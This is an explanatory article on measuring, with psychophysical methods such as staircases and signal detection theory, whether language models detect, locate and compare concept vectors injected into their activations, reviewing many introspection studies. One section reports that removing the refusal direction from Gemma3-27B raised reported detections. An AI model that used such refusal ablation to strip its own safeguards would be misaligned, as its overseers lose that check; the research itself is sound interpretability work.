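The staircase changes direction four times, at differences of 2, 3, 1 and 2. Psychologists call these points reversals and usually estimate the threshold by averaging them, which gives 2 here. So this model would need strengths of about 4 and 6 to be right 70.7 percent of the time.

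Twelve trials are far too few for a real estimate. If the model had guessed correctly on trial 10, the difference would have dropped to zero, leaving no stronger injection to identify. Real experiments run longer and use smaller steps as they go. *Psychophysics with children*, which tested how well people compare speeds, interleaved two staircases of 32 trials each and reduced the step from 0.2 of the current value to 0.1 after the first reversal and 0.05 after the second. The experimenters also mixed in very easy "catch trials" to see how often participants lapsed.

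Averaging the reversals discards most of the answers. Lilljebjörn and colleagues used a staircase only to choose the differences to test, then fitted a psychometric function to all the answers, which also gave them an estimate of bias. Their participants tended to feel the second of two equal accelerations as stronger.

Bayesian methods combine choosing which differences to test with estimating the threshold. They start with a probability for every possible threshold and update these probabilities after each answer. For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and that at a difference of 2 the model would be right 95 percent of the time if the threshold is 1 and 60 percent if it is 3. A wrong answer then raises the probability that the threshold is 3 from 50 to 89 percent, while a right answer lowers it to 39 percent.

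QUEST, an early method of this kind, places each trial near the current best estimate of the threshold. The Psi method and QUEST+ choose the strength that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. According to *ALINE* (2025), which used both as benchmarks, QUEST+ can estimate all four parameters of the curve together, while a variant called Psi-marginal focuses on the ones the experimenter cares about. All of these methods assume the shape of the curve, which is risky with injected vectors.

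### Models as observers of images

Researchers have used psychophysical methods on models that take images as input. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed models images of patterned noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether there was a pattern. For each pattern size, they fitted a curve to the rate of "yes" answers and took the contrast at which the curve reached 50 percent as the threshold. Some models resembled humans in which pattern sizes they detected best, and others in their overall sensitivity, but none resembled humans in both.

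The thresholds also depended heavily on which of 25 wordings the experimenters used. It is hard to tell whether the wording changed what the models could detect or only how readily they said yes. The fitted curve starts at zero, so it cannot account for a model that reports a pattern in a blank image.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B forced choices, such as which of two circles is larger. Its answers followed ordinary S-shaped curves, but in the size task it was strongly biased toward the upper circle. When the circles were the same size, the fitted curve put its probability of choosing the lower one at only about 12.5 percent. A single staircase in which the lower circle was always larger would have made this bias look like poor sensitivity.

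### Fresh trials and graded answers

People get tired during an experiment, learn from earlier trials and try to balance their answers. An experimenter testing a model avoids these problems by starting every trial in a new conversation, so no answer affects the next. Watanabe (2026) used this method in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* to ask two Claude models 460,800 questions about optical illusions.

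Experimenters with access to the logits can also measure the difference between the logits for the two answers on each trial, as well as whether the answer was right. If the logits for "1" and "2" are 3 and 2, the difference is 1, which gives "1" a probability of 73 percent at temperature 1 if those are the only two options. *Introspection or confusion?*, an online post about injected concepts, recommends measuring the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" because an injection too weak to change the answer can still change that difference. In the image tasks of Kumaran and colleagues, the difference between the two logits rose roughly linearly with the difference between the stimuli.

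A graded measure, such as stated confidence, can reveal sensitivity that a model's answers do not. Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B whether anything in its computation had changed. The model gave the same answer on every usable trial, so its psychometric curve would be flat, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after a real change. Comparing its confidence on one altered and one unaltered run would identify the altered run about 65 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

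### Where the noise comes from

Psychometric curves slope because something varies between trials. In people, much of that variation is in the nervous system, which responds slightly differently to the same tone each time. A language model has no such noise because, as Kumaran and colleagues note, identical inputs give identical logits.

Sampling at a temperature above zero makes the answers vary, but the experimenter sets the temperature. Suppose that for one prompt, the logit for the right answer exceeds the logit for the wrong answer by half the difference in injection strength. At temperature 1, the model needs a difference of 2.2 to be right 75 percent of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it needs 1.1. At temperature 0, it is right for any difference above zero. A threshold measured by repeating a single prompt therefore depends on the temperature as much as on the model.

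Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing many images with the same difference between the stimuli but different irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of the shapes. The equivalent in an injection experiment is to vary the sentences, the wording of the prompt and the concept. A threshold then describes how large a difference has to be for the answer to hold across those variations, and it depends on which variations the experimenter includes.

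Detection depends heavily on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at the same layer and at strength 4. The model detected 55 of them at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63. Averaging over concepts can therefore produce a curve that fits none of them. If a model starts to detect half of the concepts at strength 2 and the other half at strength 6, the average curve is flat at 50 percent between those strengths. A one-up-one-down staircase that draws a new concept for each trial would drift within that range, and its average of about 4 would not be the threshold for any concept.

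The answer format also affects accuracy. Zou and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten positions they had altered. It was right on 72 percent of trials when the labels were digits in order and on 27 percent when they were number words in a shuffled order.

Error bars are affected too, because a thousand trials that reuse 20 prompts and 19 concepts are not a thousand independent observations. Repeating them more often makes the estimate precise only for those prompts and concepts. Ferrara therefore calculates uncertainty by resampling whole test items, with all their trials.

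Because the model has no internal noise, an experimenter can also use binary search to find the strength at which the logit for "yes" overtakes the logit for "no" on a fixed prompt. Ten runs narrow a range of 0 to 8 to an interval less than 0.01 wide. Repeating the search for many prompts gives a threshold for each, and the share of prompts with a threshold below x is the psychometric function at x. This method works only if the answer to each prompt switches once as strength rises.

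### When the curve turns down

A staircase assumes that a stronger stimulus is always easier to detect. This may not hold for injected vectors. Lindsey's success rates rise and then fall as the injection gets stronger, which suggests that the model's answer may switch back at high strengths.

Suppose a model is right on 55 percent of two-way trials at strength 1, 85 percent at strength 3 and 60 percent at strength 8. A two-down-one-up staircase that starts at 8 steps down with probability 0.6², or 36 percent, and otherwise steps up. Each step up lowers the model's accuracy further, so the staircase climbs to the highest strength allowed. The curve crosses 70.7 percent twice, once rising and once falling, and the staircase settles only at the first crossing. Anywhere above the second, it tends to keep climbing. The same problem can affect a difference threshold even if the staircase starts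 with a small difference, because at a high pedestal the stronger of the two injections may already be in the range where the model fails.

Leaving garbled replies out of the count can hide the fall, but the remaining replies may be an unusual sample. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), only 72 to 77 percent of the answers were usable at the strongest injections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* kept any strength at which at least 5 percent of the replies at every layer were coherent, so some of its detection rates could be based on a small minority of trials. Rubin and colleagues compare only the logits of the nine digits the model can answer with, so they always get an answer, even from a model that can no longer write a sentence.

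One precaution is to find the usable range of strengths first. Fornasiere and colleagues set the lower limit at the highest strength at which a model was still guessing which of two sentences they had disturbed. They set the upper limit at the last strength before accuracy fell below 95 percent on an easy question about the disturbed text, such as which sentence was about animals. Some ranges were narrow. For Gemma4-31B, the strongest usable noise was little more than twice the weakest.

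### When to use a full grid

No published study appears to run a staircase on the strength of an injected vector. The injection experiments described so far used fixed sets of strengths. The closest procedure is the binary search for a model's ceiling, which doesn't measure a detection or discrimination threshold.

Fixed strengths are a sensible choice for a first experiment. Testing a grid of them shows whether the curve turns down, levels off early or differs between concepts, any of which could distort a staircase's estimate without an obvious sign in the result. Trials are also easier to run on models than on people. Fornasiere and colleagues ran at least 1,000 at each strength, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points if the trials are independent. The trials in a grid can also run in parallel, while each trial in a staircase can't start until the previous one finishes.

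Staircases become more useful when there are many thresholds to measure. Fifty concepts at five layers and five pedestals make 1,250 difference thresholds. A grid with 100 trials at each of five differences for each threshold would take 625,000 trials, while a 64-trial staircase for each threshold would take 80,000. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found a similar kind of saving in ordinary tests of language models. Choosing each new trial based on the results so far, rather than spreading the trials evenly, cut the number of generated replies by 43 to 44 percent on tests of models acting as agents. It saved little on a test where the models treated nearly every prompt the same way.

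The two approaches can also be used in sequence. A coarse grid of strengths, tested on a few concepts, would show where accuracy rises with strength, and staircases confined to that range could then cover the remaining concepts. Each staircase should use one concept and vary the sentences and wording. It should also include some trials with no difference to measure position bias and some with a large difference to measure lapses.

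## The weakest injection a model can detect

A threshold taken from a curve of "yes" answers is only meaningful if the model answers "yes" because it detects the injection. In at least one small model, the curve rises steeply even though the "yes" answers don't come from detection.

### A rising curve without detection

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the experimenters told Llama 3.1 8B that they might inject a thought at a certain sentence. They then injected a concept vector there and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, with YES or NO as the answer. They compared the logits for the two words instead of sampling replies. Without an injection, the logit for NO was 3.96 higher, which gives YES a probability of about 2 percent if only those two answers are possible. Injecting a vector of length 5 at layer 0 moved the difference towards YES by 3.19 on average, which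 raises the probability to about 32 percent. Measured against the model's initial preference for NO, 97.3 percent of these trials counted as detections.

The experimenters then kept the injections and asked questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The same injection moved the difference towards YES by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. So the curve shows how strongly the vector pushes this model towards YES on any question, and nothing in it is specific to detecting an injection.

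Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions and found no such push, which rules out one strong enough to flip any answer. The result is weaker evidence against a moderate push, because he counted replies to questions that the model already answered "no" by default. Suppose an injection adds 4.4 to the logit for "yes" on every question. A question that starts at 0.8 percent "yes" rises to 40 percent, but one that starts at 0.001 percent rises to only 0.08 percent, a change too small to notice by counting replies.

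Control questions with less certain answers are a harder test. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, included several kinds of control question when they injected concepts into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Injection shifted answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. It shifted answers on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by up to 8 points, and answers about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8. Answers to the question about injection shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts they shifted less than the answers about misconceptions. Some of the shift on the injection question therefore looks like a general effect on uncertain answers.

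*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of six models that take images as well as text, found no general push towards "yes". The models answered "yes" to unrelated false questions at most 8 percent of the time under a concept injection, compared with 5 to 10 percent without an injection or with a random vector. A push towards "yes" can therefore explain all of the apparent detection in one model and little of it in another, so each model needs its own control.

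### Finding the injected sentence

A forced choice between sentences avoids this bias. *Detecting the Disturbance* showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept vector into one of them, and had the model fill in the sentence number in a reply that already said it had detected a thought. It repeated this with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a model that always chose sentence 1 would score 10 percent, the same as guessing.

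The model named the right sentence 88 percent of the time with vectors of length 5 at layer 2. If the evidence for each sentence follows a bell curve with the same spread, this corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. At layer 0, the model located the "Origami" vector in every trial at a length of only 2, even though its yes/no answers had shown no sign of detection at that layer.

The threshold for "Origami" at layer 0 lies below length 2, the weakest injection tested. For late injections there may be no threshold, since accuracy fell to chance or below from layer 11 onwards. The experimenters argue that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. Part of the decline could also come from using the same vector lengths at every layer. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of length 5 is a smaller share of it at later layers. This can't be the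 whole explanation, because Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to the activations at each layer and still got much better results at layer 0 than at layer 6.

Victor Godet independently reached similar conclusions in the online post *Introspection or confusion?*. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, he found that injections pushed a Mistral model towards "yes" about as much on questions like whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on the question about injection. In a later test without yes-or-no answers, accuracy was still above chance. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used his sentence test to measure small models trained for the task, for the same reason the Llama experimenters did.

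Even a model that does well on this test can miss information that is easy to read from its activations. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt, where OLMo 3 32B chooses its answer from nine sentences. The classifier was right on 99.1 percent of trials and the model on 89.6 percent. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the model's d′ is about 2.9 and the classifier's is about 4.3, which puts the model's observer efficiency at no more than about one half. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the classifier was already right on 98.3 percent of trials, while the model was still at chance. A model can therefore have a high threshold because it has not learned to use a signal, rather than because the signal is weak.

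### Models trained to detect injections

None of these models had been trained to detect injections. *Steering Awareness* tested how much training helps by fine-tuning seven open models on 500 concepts at six strengths, from 0.5 to 16 times the raw concept vector. It injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

In half of the training examples, the model had to report an injection and name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. An eighth contained a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, and the last eighth had no injection. The right answer in both of these cases was that there was no injected thought. The researchers also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions, but this only partly preserved the models' other abilities.

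They then tested the models on 121 new concepts at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
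| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in 125 trials without an injection. The true rate is probably above zero, at least for Gemma 2 9B, which gave false alarms on 4 to 6 percent of trials without an injection in a separate test of injections at the first, middle and last tokens.

Model size doesn't explain which models learned the task well. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the Llama model ten times its size, and the researchers don't know why the smaller Llama and DeepSeek models did so much worse.

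### Why direction matters

Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected 94 percent of random vectors that were as long as concept vectors. Training had taught the model to answer "no" to random vectors, so this result shows that it can tell them from concept vectors, not that it can't detect them. It may well need to detect both kinds to tell them apart.

A second test used vectors derived in ten ways, some from the same concept data, and all scaled to the same length. Cosine similarity measured how closely each vector's direction matched that of the training vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. Gemma detected 89 to 96 percent of vectors with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, 64 percent at 0.7, and 1 to 9 percent at 0.2 to 0.3. It detected none of the random vectors, whose similarity was close to 0.

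Those misses were measured at only one vector length. If the model mainly responds to the part of a vector that lies along a familiar direction, a vector with a similarity of 0.3 to that direction should need to be about three times as long as one that lies fully along it to have the same effect. An experimenter would have to test longer misaligned vectors to find out whether the model detects them above a higher threshold or not at all. Claude Opus 4.1 did start to report random vectors once Lindsey made them long enough.

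The length of a concept's vector is also a poor guide to whether an untrained model detects the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a slight negative correlation (−0.15) between vector length and detection rate in Gemma3-27B. The paper also tested vectors along the line from the average undetected concept through the average detected one. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve along that line and reached 50 percent slightly beyond the average detected concept. Changing an injection's direction can therefore make it detectable, much as changing its strength can.

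The layer matters too, although *Steering Awareness* gives two conflicting sets of results for Gemma 2 9B. In one set, where the researchers trained and tested at the same depth, detection was 95 to 100 percent between halfway and five-sixths of the way through the network. At a quarter of the way, the model claimed an injection on every clean trial. In the other set, detection was 87 to 91 percent at the later depths and 12 percent at a quarter. Both sets suggest that this type of training works poorly for early injections, the opposite of the pattern in the sentence tests. To name a sentence, the network must carry a trace of the injection from one position to another, which takes several layers, while a detector for the last token can use the trace where it is.

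### The best possible detector

The signal-to-noise ratio given earlier is also the d′ of the best possible reader of the activations. *Steering Awareness* derives this ratio from the matched filter, a standard result in signal processing. Suppose that activations at the chosen layer and token follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and that an injection adds αv and changes nothing else. The reader is given μ, Σ, v, α and one activation h, and must decide whether h contains the injection.

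The natural measure of evidence is how much more probable h is with the injection than without it. For bell curves with the same spread, the logarithm of that ratio is:

log ratio = α·s − ½α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Only s depends on the activation, so the reader can calculate s and report an injection when s exceeds a cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule gives more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

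Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. For example, an activation might have two independent entries with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an injection might add α to both. The filter divides each entry by its variance, so the weights are 0.25 and 4, and a shift in the second entry counts sixteen times as much as an equal shift in the first.

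The separation follows from the averages and the spread of s. Without an injection, s averages 0. With one, it averages α·vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Its variance is vᵀΣ⁻¹v in both cases, so dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives:

d′ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the example with two entries, this is α√(0.25 + 4), or about 2.06α. A reader that just added the two entries would get 0.97α, so it would need an injection more than twice as strong to perform as well.

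The researchers also think the formula explains why trained models don't respond to vectors that point the wrong way, but this requires the extra assumption that the detector responds only to directions it has learned. Activations vary little along most random directions, so a reader who knew the random vector in advance would probably find it easier to detect than a concept vector of the same length. Models instead detect concept vectors more easily, which shows how far they are from this ideal.

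### Fitting the formula to a real curve

The trained Gemma 2 9B detected 0 percent of injections at strength 0.5, 56 percent at strength 1 and 94 percent at strength 2. The researchers describe this sharp rise as consistent with the matched filter, but a simple calculation, not in their paper, suggests the rise is too sharp for that.

Write D for √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) and τ for the cutoff, measured in standard deviations above the average without an injection. The predicted rate of "yes" is then Φ(αD − τ), where Φ is again the inverse of z. The last two points give two equations:

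D − τ = z(0.56) = 0.15

2D − τ = z(0.94) = 1.55

Subtracting one from the other gives D = 1.40, and so τ = 1.25. The 50 percent threshold is τ/D, or about 0.9 times the raw concept vector. With these values, the model should also report 29 percent of injections at strength 0.5 and give false alarms on about 10 percent of clean trials. Neither prediction held. The model gave no false alarms in 125 clean trials, which would have about a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the trials were independent and the false alarm rate were 10 percent.

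One way to make the formula fit is to allow for lapses, which are injections the model misses however strong they are. Detection seems to have levelled off by strength 2, since it averaged about 92 percent across the test concepts at strength 4. If the lapse rate is 6 percent, the last point barely constrains the slope, and the curve could be much steeper.

| Strength | Observed | Without lapses (D = 1.4, τ = 1.25) | With 6% lapses (D = 5.15, τ = 4.9) |
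|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The second fit requires a cutoff nearly five standard deviations above the average. The model may need such a strict cutoff because it has to check for hundreds of concepts, while the ideal reader only has to check for one known concept. If the model compared its activations with 500 independent templates and the total chance of a false alarm were kept to 1 percent, each template would need a cutoff of about 4.1 standard deviations, which weak injections would almost never exceed.

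The two fits give nearly the same 50 percent threshold but very different sensitivities. At strength 1, d′ is 1.4 in the first fit and more than 5 in the second. It is therefore fairly well established that this model's threshold is near one raw concept vector, but the model's d′ is close to unknown.

The points on this curve can't come from the same evenly weighted trials as the main results. Even with perfect detection at strengths 4 and 8, they would average only 87.5 percent over the four test strengths, less than the 90.8 percent reported there. The main evaluation used one fixed question, so the slope mostly reflects differences between concepts rather than the variation between prompts that the formula assumes.

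### What a change of prompt does

Besides training, a longer prompt can raise detection rates. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during a first exchange of messages, removed the injection, then asked the model about it and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". With no extra information, that probability was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

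A more relaxed criterion can't explain this improvement. If we treat the probabilities as hit and false alarm rates, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.13 with the short prompt and about 2.2 with the document. If the document had only made the model more willing to report an injection, d′ would have stayed at 0.13, and hits would have risen to only about 1 percent when false alarms reached 0.8 percent.

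The document may have changed how much of an existing signal reached the answer without making the network register the injection better. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" was close to 100 percent a few layers before the end, and the last two or three layers then suppressed it. Signal detection theory with one quantity of evidence and one criterion doesn't include a stage that suppresses the signal after the network has computed it.

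The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The average of its hit rate and its rate of correct "no" answers fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, and false alarms rose to 97 percent. Those figures imply a hit rate of about 73 percent, so the model now answered "yes" less often with an injection than without one. Its answers still carried information about the injection, but in the wrong direction. In Qwen, the highest accuracy (84 percent) came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, preceded by a page of meaningless Latin filler. Informing the model therefore doesn't fully explain the effects of these prompts.

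Some prompt changes clearly reduce sensitivity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, two alternative prompts gave more false alarms and fewer hits than the original in both models tested. One described injections as being "on the tip of your tongue", and the other didn't mention injections. A shift in criterion can't explain this result, because a greater readiness to say "yes" would raise hits as well as false alarms. Prompts may also affect naming the injected concept more than detecting the injection, as priming did in both models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. A score that requires both, like Lindsey's, can then rise with little change in the detection threshold.

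### Refusals and the problem of zero false alarms

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. A change of criterion is therefore a plausible explanation for the higher detection rate. After the removal, d′ was 1.8. Its earlier value can't be calculated reliably because the false alarm rate was too low to measure.

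| Assumed false alarm rate before removal | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Depending on which row is right, removing refusals raised the model's sensitivity, left it about the same or lowered it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the original false alarm rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent control trials with no false alarms. *Did I See It or Think It?* comes closer than most papers, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials, which puts the true rate between about 0.06 and 0.9 percent.

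*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports gains in four more models, measured as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Response bias also affects this difference. In the middle row of the table, it rises from 10.7 to 56.5 points with almost no change in d′. Replacing the refusal direction with a random direction as a control gave little or no gain, which shows that refusals matter but not whether they affect sensitivity or the criterion.

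The researchers think that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. To test this, they fine-tuned five models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed internal states or functional equivalents and the other denied them. Detection rose in most of the models while false alarms stayed near zero. Training for an emotional tone instead sharply increased false alarms, and training for tentative wording had no effect. These results are consistent with a learned habit of denial, which in signal detection terms is mostly a strict criterion.

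Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain that way. The researchers trained a single vector and added it permanently at layer 29 of Gemma3-27B. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. A rise that large needs a shift of at least 2.3 standard deviations. If only the criterion had moved, and false alarms were still below 3 percent afterwards, the original false-alarm rate must have been below about 1 in 60,000. That is possible, and the bell-curve assumption is untested so far from the average, but a real gain in the sensitivity of the answers seems more likely.

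Dong and colleagues faced a related problem when they used injected vectors to change how readily models call tools. They accepted only strengths at which d′ stayed within 25 percent of its original value, and no strength qualified for one of their sixteen models. A similar check on refusal removal would need a measurable false alarm rate in the original model, and running more control trials helps only if the trials differ from each other. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the false alarm rate of zero applies to prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Outside that range, some numbers cause false reports without any injection, and "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report detecting apples.

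Running sentence localisation at the same injection strengths before and after removing the refusal direction could avoid this problem. Accuracy should rise if the answers have become more sensitive to the injection, and stay the same if only the model's readiness to say "yes" has changed.

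## Telling a stronger injection from a weaker one

To find the one injected sentence among ten, a model only has to detect whether each sentence contains an injection. If two sentences both contain one, detecting it no longer tells them apart, and the right answer depends on how strong each injection is.

### Two sentences, two strengths

*Detecting the Disturbance* showed Llama 3.1 8B two short sentences and told it that one had a stronger injected thought than the other. The experimenters added the same concept vector to every token of both sentences but scaled it differently in each, for instance to length 7 in the first and length 3 in the second. The prompt ended with an unfinished reply that lacked only the sentence number, and they compared the logits for "1" and "2". They then repeated the test with the two strengths swapped.

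The score also corrects for the model's preference between the positions. In an invented example, the logit for "1" is 0.8 higher than the logit for "2" when neither sentence has an injection. With the stronger injection in sentence 1, the lead grows by 0.7 to 1.5, which counts as right. With the stronger injection in sentence 2, the lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.3, which also counts as right. The model would have printed "1" both times, so only one of its printed answers would be correct. Because the score measures which way the injections push the answer, it can be much higher than the share of printed answers that are correct.

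The paper describes the scoring in two ways. In one passage, a trial counts as correct only if both halves are right, and in another, the score is the average over the halves. Guessing independently on each half would score 25 percent under the first rule and 50 percent under the second. The paper gives chance as 50 percent, so the reported scores are probably averages.

The experimenters tested the strength pairs (2,6), (3,5), (3,7) and (4,8) at 15 layers, with 10 concepts, 30 pairs of sentences and both orders. That makes 36,000 runs, or 600 for each combination of layer and strengths. At layer 3, accuracy was 83 percent for (3,7) and 73 percent for (2,6). The model did worse on (3,5) than on (3,7), as expected if its answers track the size of the difference. Accuracy fell sharply for injections at later layers and averaged 47 percent from layer 15 onwards.

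A related test suggests why early injections work better. The experimenters injected a vector of length 6 into one of five sentences at layer 2, then checked which sentence gained the most attention from the last token of the prompt. In all 32 of layer 3's attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, it was the injected sentence on every trial. The right answer formed much later, with the logit lens giving the right sentence 28 percent of the time at layer 4 and 72 percent at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 comes too late for most of that processing.

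But these measurements concern location. The model can compare strengths only if the shift in attention, or some other trace, also grows with the length of the vector. The experimenters didn't test whether it does.

### How coarse the comparison is

In units of noise, 83 percent correct is a d′ of about 1.35, and 73 percent is about 0.87. Both values are modest, given that the stronger injection was about 2.3 times as strong as the weaker one in the first case and about 3 times as strong in the second.

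The injections were also large compared with the activations they were added to. Rubin and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 2.46 at layer 2 of the same model, so strengths of 2 to 8 are roughly 0.8 to 3.2 times that length.

It is tempting to read a difference threshold off these results, but the four pairs are a poor basis for one.

| Pair | Pedestal | Difference | Stronger divided by weaker |
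|---|---|---|---|
| (2,6) | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| (3,5) | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| (3,7) | 3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| (4,8) | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

Estimating a threshold requires a curve of accuracy against difference in strength at a single pedestal. Three of the four pairs have the same difference. Only the pedestal of 3 has two points on its curve, which are too few to estimate the threshold, slope and lapse rate.

The threshold, meaning the difference in strength at which the model is correct 75 percent of the time, can only be estimated by making assumptions. If d′ grows in proportion to the difference and the model never lapses, the threshold would be 2.8 for a pedestal of 3 and 4.4 for a pedestal of 2. But the 83 percent average across the ten concepts could also come from seven concepts at 97 percent and three at 50 percent. The threshold for the seven could then be far below 2.8, and the other three would have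 no threshold.

Weber's law predicts that (2,6) is easier because it has the larger ratio, but the two scores are in the opposite order. Two scores from one layer are only weak evidence, though.

### The best of sixty scores

The 83 percent is also the highest score among 60 combinations of layer and strength pair, so it probably overstates the true accuracy. Suppose the three pairs with a difference of 4 had a true accuracy of 78 percent at each of the first six layers. With 300 independent trials per score, the highest of those 18 scores would be about 82 percent on average.

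If the model had guessed every time, the best of 60 scores would be about 57 percent, so luck can't explain the whole result. Llama 3.1 8B registers something about relative strength when the injection comes early, but how much is uncertain.

Choosing the settings on one set of trials and measuring accuracy on another removes this bias. Rubin and colleagues chose the injection layer and strength using two of their three batches of prompts and scored the model on the third, then rotated the batches. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength using calibration prompts and tested on prompts built from different words. Their test scores are free of this bias, but they cover only the concepts that worked best.

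### Training on one task and testing on another

Three of the researchers who ran the Llama experiment repeated it on six Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. They used the pairs (1,5), (2,10) and (10,50), so the stronger vector was always five times as long as the weaker one. They conclude that models with as few as 2 billion parameters can locate and compare injections with accuracy well above chance, and that this ability generally grows with size. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters performed at or below chance.

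They then tried a method they call introspection fine-tuning on three Llama models. Each training example has ten sentences, one of them with an injected vector of length 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the training rewards the model for giving that sentence's number. In one variant the model also has to name the concept. None of the examples involves comparing strengths. The scores below are averages over all the layers and strengths tested, on 50 concepts that weren't in the training data. The trained versions in the table all learned from injections at randomly chosen layers.

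| Llama model | Locating one of ten | Comparing two strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| 1B, trained to locate | 60.6% | 47.8% |
| 1B, trained to locate and name | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| 3B, untrained | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| 3B, trained to locate | 34.7% | 42.5% |
| 8B, untrained | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| 8B, trained to locate | 28.3% | 48.1% |

The researchers' main claim is that training raised the smallest model's score on locating from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, and that the gain carried over to comparing, where the score rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent. But the 60.6 and 52.2 percent scores come from different trained versions of the model, and the version that was best at locating reached only 47.8 percent on comparing.

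The two tasks seem only loosely related in the other models as well. The 3B model more than doubled its score on locating but gained 0.9 points on comparing. The version of the 8B model that scored highest on comparing, at 52.6 percent, was trained with injections at a single layer and scored just 22.7 percent on locating. Each version's scores also come from its best point in training, which favours high scores.

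A small model can learn to report graded internal quantities, at least if it doesn't have to put them into words. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its neurons was at a given word, using an added output that produces a number. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when the researchers overwrote that activity with random values, the reports often failed to follow, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it. Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of the problem.

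Introspection fine-tuning avoids that shortcut, because the text is the same whichever sentence has the injection. But the fine-tuned Llama models weren't tested on natural activations, and Tang and colleagues argue that a model that reports accurately only on artificial changes is detecting anomalies. The skill that Tang and colleagues trained also didn't extend to neurons or layers outside the training data, so weak transfer from locating injections to comparing their strength isn't surprising.

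### Scores below one half

The untrained averages in the table are strange, because a model that can't compare strengths should score about 50 percent, not 30. A preference for one position doesn't explain it. Write a for the rate at which the model chooses sentence 1 when that sentence has the stronger injection, and b for the rate at which it chooses sentence 1 when that sentence has the weaker one. If the model always chooses one of the two sentences, then:

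accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A model that always answers "1" has a = b = 1 and scores 50 percent. For a score of 30.2 percent, b has to exceed a by about 40 points, so the model would be choosing sentence 1 far more often when that sentence has the *weaker* injection. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because 50 concepts would give a standard error of about 6.5 points even if all the answers for a concept were right or wrong together.

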